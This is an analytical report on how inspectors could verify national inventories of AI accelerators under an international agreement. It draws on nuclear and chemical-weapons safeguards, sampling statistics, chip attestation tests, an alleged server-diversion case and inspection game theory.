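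The same arithmetic applies to swapped accelerators as to missing ones, but counting won't reveal a swap, so inspectors have to identify each chip. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. The glossary lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways to conceal a diversion, and Krieger and colleagues excluded from their calculations any dummy pins whose signal resembles that of spent fuel.

The concept of bias defects applies less well to chips. A state can take a little plutonium from each of thousands of items and melt it together, but it can't remove 2 percent of a chip. It could replace each accelerator with one that is 90 percent as fast, but it would gain only a tenth of a chip's computing power per swap and need 500,000 swaps to reach its goal. A sample of 30 would probably include a swapped chip, but inspectors would have to measure its speed or check its identity to notice.

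The more serious bias defect would be tampering. If an agreement relied on chips to record what they compute, as Shavit proposed, a country could alter the chips it used for a forbidden project so that they kept false records. In nuclear safeguards, a small number of precise measurements is enough because subtle defects have to be numerous. Tampering would change each chip very little, and the country would have to alter only the chips in the project. To detect 50,000 tampered chips in the example country, inspectors would therefore have to give all 300 chips in the sample the most thorough examination available.

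### Where chips are easier to verify, and where they are harder

Random sampling works better for chips than for much nuclear material because a single chip is a tiny part of the goal quantity. In the example pond, four of the 2,500 assemblies hold enough plutonium for a weapon, so inspectors must check 44 percent of the pond to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. In the example country, they need to check only 231 of five million chips for the same chance of detection. Bevill and colleagues describe a still harder case, a hypothetical but realistic enrichment plant where inspectors measure 137 of 1,800 uranium cylinders. One cylinder of enriched uranium there holds four fifths of a significant quantity. If a state nearly emptied that cylinder and took the rest of the significant quantity from the depleted uranium, inspectors would have only an 11 percent chance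 of detecting it.

Counting chips also avoids measurement error. In plants that process nuclear material as powder or liquid, the IAEA expects measured amounts not to match the records exactly. The glossary gives a standard uncertainty of 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, so a plant that handled 1,000 kg could be off by 10 kg, more than a significant quantity, without any theft. A state can try to hide a theft inside that uncertainty. Chips can be counted exactly and have individual serial numbers, so any difference between the declared inventory and the chips on site is either a mistake or a diversion. Chips of one model are also nearly identical, so they are easy to sort into strata.

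AI chips are much easier to move than spent nuclear fuel. A server fits in a van, while operators have to shield spent fuel and lift it with heavy machinery. Inspectors can also install detectors that register radiation from nuclear material as it passes through a doorway, but servers give off no such signal. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility during an inspection as a way to conceal a diversion. Borrowing servers would be far easier, so surprise visits would matter more for data centers.

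Stolen chips are also ready to use once they have power, cooling and a network. The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly from how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon parts, which it estimates at one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and seven to ten days for plutonium metal. With stolen chips, inspectors would have only as long as the forbidden run lasts. On 50,000 H100s, that could be a month, roughly the same as for spent fuel. But a run just large enough to break the MIRI draft's limit could take less than six hours, which is too short for any schedule of visits.

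Most nuclear material is in specialized plants, and states must tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as they decide to build it. Accelerators can run in any building with enough power and cooling, and the IAEA's formula doesn't include the time inspectors would spend travelling between sites.

The goal quantity for chips would also need regular revision, because chips get faster every year. The 1982 manual used 8 kg of plutonium in its examples, and the glossary still gave 8 kg forty years later, because the physics of a bomb had not changed. Negotiators could avoid reopening the agreement each time by defining the goal quantity as an amount of computing power and fixing in advance how to convert it into a number of chips.

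## How can an inspector tell that a chip is the one declared?

A random draw can send an inspector to the right slot in the right rack, but a fake may be sitting there. The recognition probability is the chance that an inspector who examines a falsified item notices that it is false. In a single check, the chance of detecting a diversion is the chance of selecting a falsified item multiplied by the recognition probability, r. If a share D/N of the declared chips is false, n checks give a detection probability of

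p = 1 − (1 − r × D/N)^n

Suppose the example country has diverted 50,000 of its 5,000,000 chips and replaced them with fakes. Each check then has a 1 percent chance of landing on a fake. If a check exposes a fake only 60 percent of the time, its chance of revealing the diversion falls to 0.6 percent. The 230 checks that would have given a 90 percent chance of detection now give 75 percent, and inspectors need about 383 checks to get back to 90 percent.

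The formula assumes that each check has an independent chance of recognizing a fake, as it would if inspectors were sometimes careless. But fakes from one workshop are likely to be equally good. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the inspectors' method always exposes this kind of fake and a 40 percent chance that it never does. Then 230 checks give only a 54 percent chance of detection, and inspectors would need a better test, not more checks, to raise it above 60 percent.

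### The Super Micro case

The most detailed public account of faked AI servers comes from a US criminal case. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant. The account below is the prosecutors' and has not yet been presented at trial.

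According to a US Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without the required US license. At least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in spring 2025.

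As the orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarizes the indictment. The defendants allegedly responded with false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data-center space for its purchases. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor for an audit in late 2024.

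A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Sun and Chang allegedly prepared for it by filling the buyer's warehouses with dummy servers, non-working replicas in the manufacturer's boxes. Sun expected to need about 100 people, along with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus. During the audit, the manufacturer's compliance employee was allegedly off site, at entertainment the buyer had paid for. Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. The Justice Department puts the number of dummies across the whole scheme in the thousands.

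In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer to check on the servers. Prosecutors allege that before the visit, Sun and a broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael", from the buyer's law firm, and answered questions.

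Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The court will sentence him in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026).

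If the allegations are true, the August audit failed because the person who should have examined the servers was elsewhere. An officer did come in December, so the outcome depended on whether the officer could recognize what the servers were. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection, and the officer may or may not have been deceived by it.

A better random sample would not have helped with either check. If all 2,107 units were dummies, an inspector could have detected one by connecting the server from any single box to power and seeing that it would not start.

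Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that companies should submit the names and credentials of their representatives in advance, so that inspectors can compare them on arrival. They also recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering on labels and test whether the equipment works. Testing is difficult in a warehouse, where servers sit in boxes without power. An agreement could require each storage site to keep a bench with enough power and cooling to start any server that inspectors choose.

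### Five tests, from a sticker to a computation

The tests below run from the cheapest and weakest to the most demanding.

| Test | What a pass shows | Access inspectors need | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | An object with the declared number is there | Sight of the server or chip | A dummy with a copied label |
| Count inside the server | The right number of parts look like accelerators | A server that the operator has shut down and opened | Dead or weaker parts in the right casing |
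| Power-on and electronic serial number | A working computer lists the declared numbers | A console on the running server | A computer with software altered to list false numbers |
| Cryptographic attestation | Hardware with the declared chip's secret key has just answered | A console, plus the chip maker's certificates | The real chip answering from elsewhere, or a copy of its key |
| Timed computation | Hardware of the declared speed is working | Sole use of the server for some minutes | Another chip of the same speed |

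A label on the front of a server identifies only the server. The accelerators sit inside, usually under metal heat sinks, so reading their labels takes almost as long as counting them. By counting, an inspector can find servers with some of their accelerators removed, called partial defects in nuclear safeguards, but can't tell whether the parts work.

Switching the server on would have exposed the non-working replicas in the Super Micro case. Management software on a running server can list the serial number stored in each accelerator, without anyone opening the server. But the operator controls this software and could make it show any list. Inspectors could reduce this risk by starting the server from their own storage drive. The operator could remove its own drives first, which would also keep its models and data from the inspectors. Altered firmware, the low-level code stored on the components,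 could still produce a false list.

Attestation lets an inspector check a chip's identity using a secret key that the maker puts into the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that NVIDIA's H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature, and can produce a signed report on its own state. In an inspection, the inspector's laptop would send the chip a new random number. The chip would sign that number together with a summary of its firmware, and the laptop would check the signature against the maker's certificate. A recording of an earlier answer would fail because the number is new each time. The answer would identify a particular declared chip only if the inventory listed the chip's certified identity beside its serial number.

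Ansari considers today's attestation better suited to limited tasks on a single accelerator than to verifying a training run across thousands. Checking a chip's identity is one such limited task, so inspectors could use attestation to check inventories sooner than to verify what chips compute.

A correct signature shows that the key exists, but the chip that holds it could be in another city. A dummy server with a network connection could forward the random number to the real chip and pass back the reply. Inspectors therefore have to disconnect the server from every network before they send the number, and check for hidden wireless links.

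A country might also extract the keys. Ansari finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. Intel's SGX, an older technology for protecting data inside processors, suffered a series of successful attacks. The risk depends on how much work it takes to extract each key. To hide 50,000 missing chips, the example country would need 50,000 keys. Spending days in a laboratory on each would take an enormous effort, but a software flaw might expose all of them at once. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because no hardware can be made tamper-proof.

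The parties must also trust the chip maker. A government with enough influence over a manufacturer could have it issue valid certificates for keys that belong to no real chip. Chinese inspectors in the United States would have to consider this risk when checking NVIDIA's signatures, as would American inspectors checking Chinese chips.

In a timed computation, the inspector gives the accelerator a problem and measures how long it takes. Shavit's figures imply that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a task of 6 × 10^16 operations would take it roughly a minute, and a chip a third as fast would take three minutes. The inspector should start all eight accelerators in a server at the same moment. Otherwise, one genuine chip could solve the others' problems in turn. The server must again be offline so that it can't send the problem to faster machines.

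The inspector does not need an equally fast computer to check the answers. If the task is to multiply two large matrices, A and B, the inspector can choose a random vector x and compare Cx with A(Bx), where C is the claimed product. A wrong product will almost certainly fail this test. For matrices with 50,000 rows and columns, the test takes about 1/17,000 of the arithmetic of the full multiplication, so a laptop can do it.

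Attestation establishes which chip is responding and a timed computation measures its speed, so the two checks complement each other. Neither would reliably reveal a subtle physical change to the chip's circuits. To find one, inspectors would have to cut open a few chips and examine the silicon. Ansari cites a four-level scheme for AI audits that places such destructive testing at the highest level, which its designers consider not yet feasible.

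### Combining cheap tests with strong ones

Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming their identity by attestation while they are powered on. Inspectors should choose the chips to confirm at random from those whose labels look right, because a good forgery will look right too. They should announce the choice only after reading the labels, so that the operator does not know in advance which servers need genuine chips.

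How inspectors should divide their time depends on which kind of cheating they fear. Suppose reading a label takes two minutes and attesting a chip takes thirty, including disconnecting the server. The table shows the chance of detection under three plans that each take about 115 hours of work in the example country, excluding travel.

| Plan | Hours | 50,000 chips gone, slots empty | 50,000 gone, good replicas in place | 5,000 gone, slots empty |
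|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attest 230 chips | 115 | 90% | 90% | 21% |
| Read 2,302 labels and attest 69 of those chips | 111 | over 99% | 50% | 90% |
| Read 3,450 labels | 115 | over 99% | 0% | 97% |

The mixed plan is attractive if replicas are hard to make, because it can also find much smaller diversions. But the Super Micro allegations suggest that simple replicas are easy to make. At eight accelerators per server, 50,000 chips fill 6,250 servers. A government could manage that many replicas, since 6,250 is only about three times the 2,107 units that Sun allegedly reported to Liaw.

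The alleged dummies did not work, however, and a replica that starts up and lists the right numbers would be harder to build. Inspectors using the mixed plan could switch on the servers of another 161 chips from the label sample. At ten minutes per chip, this would add 27 hours and raise the chance of detecting replicas that do not work from 50 to 90 percent. The chance of detecting replicas that only attestation can expose would remain 50 percent.

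Attestation could take little effort if it were done over the network. An operator could have every chip in a data center sign a new random number within minutes, which would show inspectors that the declared chips still existed and worked. Inspectors would then need to visit only a sample of the chips, to confirm that the signatures had come from the declared racks. Remote measurements of a chip's location might reduce those visits further.

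### Inspecting by video or by courier

Avellar and Grunewald compare on-site inspections with two cheaper ways of checking exported chips. They rate inspections as highly effective but invasive and labor-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

Inspectors could watch by video instead. One option is to cover the server rooms with fixed cameras, much as IAEA cameras in tamper-indicating housings monitor nuclear material. Each camera would have a cryptographic identity and sit within view of another camera, which would record any interference with it. Another option is for an employee to walk through the building with a camera while an auditor gives directions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both as moderately effective. Their main worry is that AI can generate a false video feed in real time. Unpredictable instructions make this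 harder, and with laser scanners tracking movement around the equipment, a cheater would have to deceive a second system too.

These precautions protect the video, but a genuine video can still show a dummy. In the August 2025 audit, a camera would have shown warehouses full of correctly labeled boxes. An auditor on a video call could ask an employee to start a chosen server and have its chips sign a random number, but could not walk around the server to check that every cable was disconnected.

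The other method is the random return request, the mail-in check that CNAS proposed for exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective. They suggest requiring owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to ship the chip from somewhere else.

Removing chips for inspection would cause little disruption to data centers. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults, or nine in every 2,000. Inspecting one in 2,000, as CNAS proposed, would add one more removal. BIS could also lend owners a spare chip while theirs was away.

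Inspectors who have the chip on their own bench can run every test in the table with their own server and software, without connecting to the operator's network. Staff would have to run the electronic tests, because an owner could move a serial number from one chip to another or send in a replica. The offices that receive the chips would also need secure storage and people trained to recognize this kind of fraud.

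Return requests would be much weaker in an agreement between states, because a chip hidden inside the country could still arrive in time. A two-hour deadline would prevent this only if the hiding place were far from the receiving office, and honest operators in remote places could not meet it.

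## How should visits be divided among thousands of data centers?

An agreement between states would need inspectors to travel to the chips, and travel would take most of their effort. In the example country, inspecting 230 chips drawn at random from the whole list would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent shortfall. On average, the draw would send inspectors to the following sites.

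| Type of site | Chips to check | Different sites to visit | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 115 | 45 | 29% |
| Medium | 83 | 76 | 50% |
| Small | 32 | 32 | 21% |
| All | 230 | 153 | 100% |

Each large site holds 1 percent of the country's chips, so most large sites come up two or three times in 230 draws, and inspectors can check several chips in one visit. A small site almost never comes up twice, so nearly every chip drawn from one requires a separate visit. On average, inspectors would check one and a half chips per visit.

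IAEA staff made more than 2,700 nuclear inspections and design checks in 2014 and spent about 13,000 calendar days in the field, or nearly five days for each (IAEA 2015). At that rate, 153 data-center visits would take more than 700 days, although the 230 checks would take only 115 hours at half an hour each. Two rounds a year in the example country alone would require about 300 visits. By comparison, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) met their target of 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

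### Choosing sites first, then chips

In two-stage sampling, inspectors first draw a sample of sites and then draw chips only from the lists of those sites, which lets them choose how many places to visit. The method is also useful because surveyors sometimes have a list of areas but no list of the people or things in them (Molefe 2022, *Optimal allocation for equal probability two-stage design*). A government that did not want to hand over five million serial numbers could at first declare only the number of chips at each site. It would have to deposit the serial numbers in sealed or encrypted form before the draw, and would then open only the lists of the chosen sites.

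Suppose inspectors can make 25 visits and want about 250 checks, slightly more than they need. They could choose the sites and chips by any of three rules, which *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2020) compares for surveys whose groups differ in size.

| Rule | Chance that inspectors check a given chip at a large site | At a medium site | At a small site |
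|---|---|---|---|
| Every site equally likely, 10 chips at each | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Every site equally likely, 0.8 percent of the chips at each | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Sites chosen in proportion to their chips, 10 chips at each | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Under the equal-chance rule, each site has a 25 in 4,000 chance of a visit, whatever its size. Inspectors check ten chips per visit, so a chip has a 10 in 200 chance of being checked at a small site they visit, but only a 10 in 50,000 chance at a large one. A country could therefore take chips from its large sites with little risk of detection.

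Checking a fixed percentage of the chips at each site gives every chip an equal chance of being checked, but inspectors would go mostly to small sites. In nearly three rounds out of four, they would visit no large site, and half the country's chips would go unexamined. When they did draw a large site, they would have to check 400 chips there.

Choice in proportion to size avoids both problems. If a site holds Nᵢ of the country's N chips and inspectors make s visits with k checks at each, the chance that they check a given chip is

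(s × Nᵢ/N) × (k/Nᵢ) = s × k/N

Every chip has the same chance of being checked, whatever the size of its site. A large site is 250 times as likely as a small one to get a visit, but during a visit each of its chips is 1/250 as likely to be among the ten that inspectors check.

Inspectors would list the sites with the number of chips at each, giving every chip a position between 1 and 5,000,000. They would pick a random position among the first 200,000 and every 200,000th position after that. The 25 positions would fall in 25 different sites, because no site holds more than 50,000 chips. At each chosen site, inspectors would draw ten serial numbers at random. If they sort the list by size first, every round will include 12 or 13 large sites, nine medium ones and three or four small ones. But they should shuffle the sites within each size group before every round. Otherwise, every round would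 select every fourth large site from a list in the same order, and an operator who saw inspectors arrive at one could work out which others were next.

The data-center sizes come from the country's own declaration, but the country gains nothing by misstating them. If it reports some of one site's chips at another site, the chance of a visit shifts with them, and each declared chip is still as likely to be checked.

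### Grouping sites by size, owner and record

Stratified sampling fixes the number of visits to each group in advance. If inspectors instead made 25 independent draws in proportion to size, about one round in twenty would include eight large sites or fewer. Stratifying prevents this but hardly changes the overall chance of detection. If all 50,000 missing chips came from the large sites, 115 checks there would have a 90.2 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 90.1 percent for 230 checks drawn from the whole list.

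The usual rule is to divide the checks in proportion to the number of chips in each stratum, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. At the fuel factory in its 1982 manual, one stratum holds about 240 tonnes of uranium and gets 470 checks. Another holds about the same amount in four times as many items and gets 475, while a third with 1.2 tonnes gets three.

Once the goal quantity and the detection probability are fixed, the cost of a check should not affect how the inspector divides the checks among strata. The manual reaches this result by treating inspection as a contest in which the state chooses where to take material and the inspector chooses the sample sizes. If the inspector made fewer checks where each one costs more, as surveyors often do, the state would take its material from the strata that were checked too little. If inspectors in the example country halved the checks at small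 sites from 32 to 16, their chance of detecting the removal of 50,000 chips from those sites would fall from 91 to 69 percent. Small sites therefore need a fifth of the visits even though they hold only a seventh of the chips, unless the agreement exempts the smallest ones.

Inspectors would divide the checks differently to measure the list's accuracy. Suppose clerks had made errors on 0.2 percent of the chips at large sites, 1 percent at medium sites and 5 percent at small ones. Inspectors would get the most precise estimate of the overall error rate by making the number of checks in each stratum proportional to its number of chips multiplied by √(e(1 − e)), where e is the stratum's error rate. That puts about 58 checks at large sites, 93 at medium sites and 79 at small ones, and gives an estimate as precise as one from about 335 checks drawn from the whole list. But inspectors would visit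 more than twice as many small sites as under proportional division, and their chance of detecting 50,000 chips missing from the large sites would fall to 69 percent. Inspectors looking for diversion should keep the proportional division and accept a rougher estimate of the error rate.

Stratifying visits by owner ensures that inspectors visit every company. It also groups together sites whose errors are likely to have common causes, such as the company's inventory software. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million AI chips to a particular company, and attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI could place only 15 percent of the world's stock in a particular facility, so inspectors would need the owners' declarations to know where to go. Separate verdicts on each company would require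 many checks, because a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent shortfall at each of ten owners would take 230 checks per owner.

A site's past record is another possible basis for strata. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that risk level and compliance history should influence how inspectors conduct their visits. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), an international standard for auditors and quality inspectors, lets the user set a trust level of low, mid or high, partly from previous results, and higher trust means a smaller sample. Its drafters expect this to encourage good record-keeping. (They use "two-stage" for something else, a second sample that inspectors draw when the first is inconclusive.)

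Rewarding a clean record with fewer visits is risky because a government that plans to cheat could behave well until it earned the reduction. If a clean record halved the sample in the example country from 230 to 115, the chance of detecting the same diversion would drop to 69 percent. Inspectors could instead keep the basic sample and use the record only to add visits to sites with past errors.

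### How chemical-weapons inspectors choose plants

The OPCW has dealt with a similar problem since 2000, when it began inspecting chemical plants that make nothing on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) describes how it has chosen them. At first it drew a country, with every country equally likely, and then a plant site within that country. This had the same flaw as giving data centers equal chances, because a site in a country with two plants was a hundred times as likely to be visited as one in a country with two hundred. The OPCW later changed to drawing sites directly, with weights that depend on where they are and what they do.

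Since 2012 the OPCW has also sorted the sites into pools. It scores each site on its number of plants, scale of production, type of products and whether inspectors have visited before. The most relevant third of each country's uninspected sites goes into pool A, the next third into B and the rest into C. Previously inspected sites go into pool D. For 2015 the OPCW planned 169 inspections among 4,278 sites. It set aside 34 for pool D and assigned 85 percent of the remaining inspections to pool A, 10 percent to B and 5 percent to C.

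OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that a site's chance of selection depended almost entirely on its pool, and that scores had little effect within a pool. Highly relevant sites made up 22 percent of those open to inspection and got 40 percent of the visits planned for 2022. Partly by chance, countries that declared between 105 and 160 sites were due to receive anywhere from two to nine inspections.

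Two of the OPCW's rules would cause trouble in an agreement about chips: the treaty limits how many of these inspections a country can receive in a year, and the OPCW reassigns any excess to other countries. In 2022, the correlation between the number of sites declared in each country and the number selected was 0.98 before the limit took effect and 0.89 after. Asian and Western countries had about 90 percent of the sites but 83 percent of the planned inspections. A similar limit on visits to the example country would protect the country with the most chips.

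Since 2019 the OPCW has also made recently inspected sites less likely to be selected again soon, because some governments complained about repeat visits. A chemical plant takes time to convert, but an operator could remove chips the day after inspectors left. If a recent visit made another one unlikely, the operator would know which sites to take them from. A chip inspectorate should therefore return every site to the draw at full weight after each visit.

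### A few long visits or many short ones?

Much of the work of a visit is the same for one chip as for fifty. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald outline, inspectors review the export license, the rack map and the shipping records beforehand, and file photographs and a written report afterwards. The UN Statistics Division gives a simple formula for the cost of a two-stage household survey, which works equally well for chips:

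C = C₀ + C₁ × s + C₂ × s × k

C₀ is the cost of planning the whole round, C₁ is the fixed cost of a visit, and C₂ is the cost of checking one more chip. As before, s is the number of sites and k is the number of chips checked at each.

Suppose that 1 percent of the chips are missing at every site. The chance that inspectors find all k chips they check at one site is 0.99^k, and the chance that they do so at all s sites is 0.99^(s × k). Detection therefore depends only on the total number of checks, n = s × k. The cost is C₀ + C₁ × s + C₂ × n, so with n fixed, each additional site adds C₁. The cheapest plan is to visit one large site and check 230 chips there. Even under a more cautious plan, inspectors would visit only a few sites and check many chips at each.

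That conclusion depends on the shortfall being the same at every site. If the country had instead emptied a single large site, inspectors who chose five sites with probability proportional to size would have a 5 percent chance of visiting it, however many chips they checked. A government that knew the plan could distribute the shortfall to make detection less likely.

Honest errors are rarely spread evenly either. A technician may forget to scan a delivery of 2,000 servers, or a company may move a hall's equipment and update the list a month late. When errors are clustered like this, checking 25 chips at one site may reveal little more than checking one. Suppose 1 percent of the country's chips have wrong entries, all at sites where the whole list is out of date. Inspectors who made ten visits and checked 25 chips at each would find no errors in nine rounds out of ten, and in most of the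 others they would find 25. The same 250 checks drawn at random from the whole list would find at least one error 92 percent of the time, and two or three on average.

The usual measure of clustering, the intraclass correlation ρ, is 0 if chips at the same site are no more alike than chips at different sites, and 1 if every chip at a site has the same status. When inspectors estimate an error rate from k checks at each site, each check provides only 1/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) as much information as an independent check. The table applies this formula to 250 checks, assuming that a visit takes four inspector-days (32 hours) before anyone checks a chip and that each check takes half an hour.

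| Plan | Visits | Hours of work | Equivalent independent checks if ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 chips drawn from the whole list | 162 | 5,300 | 250 | 250 |
| 50 sites, 5 chips each | 50 | 1,725 | 208 | 139 |
| 25 sites, 10 chips each | 25 | 925 | 172 | 89 |
| 10 sites, 25 chips each | 10 | 445 | 114 | 43 |
| 5 sites, 50 chips each | 5 | 285 | 72 | 23 |

A plan with five visits takes about a twentieth of the work of the full random draw and, with strong clustering, provides less than a tenth of the information. Survey researchers face the same choice. *Optimal sample sizes for group testing in two-stage sampling* notes that a few large clusters are cheaper to sample than many small ones, but cites simulations in which the number of clusters mattered more than the number of people in each.

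Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of checks per site that gives the most precise estimate for a given budget:

k = √((C₁/C₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With the figures in the table, C₁/C₂ is 64. If ρ is 0.05, inspectors should check about 35 chips at each site, and if it is 0.2, they should check 16. As ρ approaches 0, the formula gives more checks at fewer sites, as in the cheap plan. Inspectors would have to estimate ρ from their first rounds, so those rounds should err toward more sites.

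If ρ were 0.2, inspectors could match the precision of 230 independent checks by visiting 58 sites and checking 16 chips at each. They would make about four times as many checks but spend about 2,300 hours instead of 5,000. This works well for honest errors. But inspectors would have only a 58 percent chance of visiting any particular large site, so a country that emptied one would have a much better chance of escaping detection than under 230 separate draws.

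## Would a cheating state spread the missing chips or concentrate them?

Whether a cheating state should spread or concentrate the missing chips depends on how inspectors draw their sample. If they draw individual chips at random from the whole list, the arrangement doesn't affect the chance of detection. In the example country, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on one of the 50,000 missing chips, whether the country took one chip in every hundred at all 4,000 sites or emptied a single large site. The usual 230 draws therefore give a 90 percent chance of detection in both cases, but inspectors would have to visit about 153 sites. If they reduce travel by checking several chips at each of a few sites, a state can improve its odds of escaping detection by concentrating the missing chips.

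### What happens when inspectors visit only a few sites

Suppose the inspectors make 20 random draws, choosing each site with probability proportional to its number of chips, and check 12 chips on each visit. That makes 240 checks, slightly more than before. If the country has taken 1 percent of the chips from every site, each check has a 1 percent chance of finding a gap, and the inspectors detect the diversion 91 percent of the time. If it has instead emptied one large site that held 1 percent of its chips, the inspectors can detect the diversion only by visiting that site. Each draw has a 1 percent chance of selecting it, so 20 draws include it only 18 percent of the time.

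| Where the 50,000 chips come from | 230 chips drawn from the whole list | 20 site draws, 12 chips checked at each | 20 site draws, every chip counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the chips at every site | 90% | 91% | almost 100% |
| 5 percent of the chips at 20 large sites | 90% | 85% | 99% |
| 10 percent at ten large sites | 90% | 77% | 88% |
| 25 percent at four large sites | 90% | 55% | 56% |
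| One large site, emptied | 90% | 18% | 18% |
| 250 small sites, emptied | 90% | 18% | 18% |

In general, suppose the country takes a share g of the chips at sites that together hold a share w of the inventory. A visit with k checks finds a missing chip with probability w × (1 − (1 − g)^k), so s visits give a detection probability of

p = 1 − [1 − w × (1 − (1 − g)^k)]^s

To reach its goal, the country needs g × w = 0.01. If it takes a larger share from fewer sites, inspectors are less likely to reach one of those sites, and if they do, they will find several missing chips when one would have been enough to detect the cheating.

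Counting every chip at 20 sites would take about 484,000 checks on average and would still miss the emptied large site 82 percent of the time. If the shortfall were spread evenly, a full count at any one site would reveal it, because even a small site would be missing two of its 200 chips. Checking more chips per visit therefore mostly gives the state a reason to empty whole sites.

If inspectors choose sites in proportion to size, emptying 250 small sites carries the same risk of detection as emptying one large site, because either choice empties sites holding 1 percent of the chips. If every site had the same chance of a visit, 20 visits would reach at least one of the 250 emptied small sites about 73 percent of the time, but would reach the emptied large site only 0.5 percent of the time.

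Nuclear inspectors have to worry about both spread-out and concentrated cheating. *Sampling for the Verification of Materials Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Goeres, 1983) studied a plant in Hanau, Germany, that made reactor fuel and held about 1.3 tonnes of uranium-235. An operator who wants to divert a small amount does better by falsifying every record slightly, because each falsification is hard to distinguish from measurement error. One who wants a large amount does better by falsifying a few records heavily and hoping that inspectors don't choose them. In the paper's model, the operator's best choice changes once the amount is large enough to give inspectors a 50 percent chance of detection.

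Inspectors can count chips without measurement error, so a state has much less reason to spread a diversion thinly. It might still do so if inspectors tolerated a few clerical errors at each site, since a few missing chips could then pass as bad bookkeeping.

To have a 90 percent chance of detecting emptied sites, inspectors would have to visit 45 of the 50 large sites, about 73 medium sites and about 31 small ones. They would need to visit that many medium sites because the state could get its 50,000 chips by emptying 12 of them and half of a thirteenth. The total is roughly 150 visits, nearly as many as the 153 that 230 separate draws require. Two-stage designs therefore save almost no travel when a state knows the plan and the inspectors insist on a 90 percent chance of detection.

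### The inspection game

The state's best arrangement depends on the inspectors' plan, and vice versa. Game theorists model this as an inspection game. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned early studies in the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, starts from the possibility that a state might tamper with the items before inspectors sample them. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces the field from the debate over a nuclear test ban, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to the agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons of the late 1980s and 1990s.

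The chip inventory can be treated as a game between an inspectorate, which chooses which sites to visit, and a state that has decided to take 50,000 chips and chooses which sites to empty. The inspectorate wants the detection probability to be as high as possible, and the state wants it as low as possible. If the inspectors always went to the same sites, the state would take its chips elsewhere, and if the state always emptied a large site, the inspectors would visit only large sites. Both sides therefore have to choose at random, with set probabilities that game theorists call a mixed strategy. The solution is a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

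Suppose the inspectors can make 20 visits and check enough chips at each to notice an emptied site. The table compares four ways of dividing the visits.

| Visits to large, medium and small sites | One large site emptied | 12 and a half medium sites emptied | 250 small sites emptied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0, 2, 18 (in proportion to the number of sites) | 0% | 6% | 74% |
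| 7, 7, 6 | 14% | 19% | 36% |
| 10, 7, 3 | 20% | 19% | 20% |

A state that knew the plan would choose the type of site with the lowest figure in the row. The last plan has the highest minimum and leaves the state nearly indifferent among the three types of site. It also divides the visits almost exactly in proportion to the number of chips.

The state's half of the solution also makes the inspectors indifferent. The state would empty a large site about 45 percent of the time, medium sites 40 percent and small sites 15 percent. Inspectors who visited only large sites would then detect the diversion 18 percent of the time, slightly less often than with the balanced plan.

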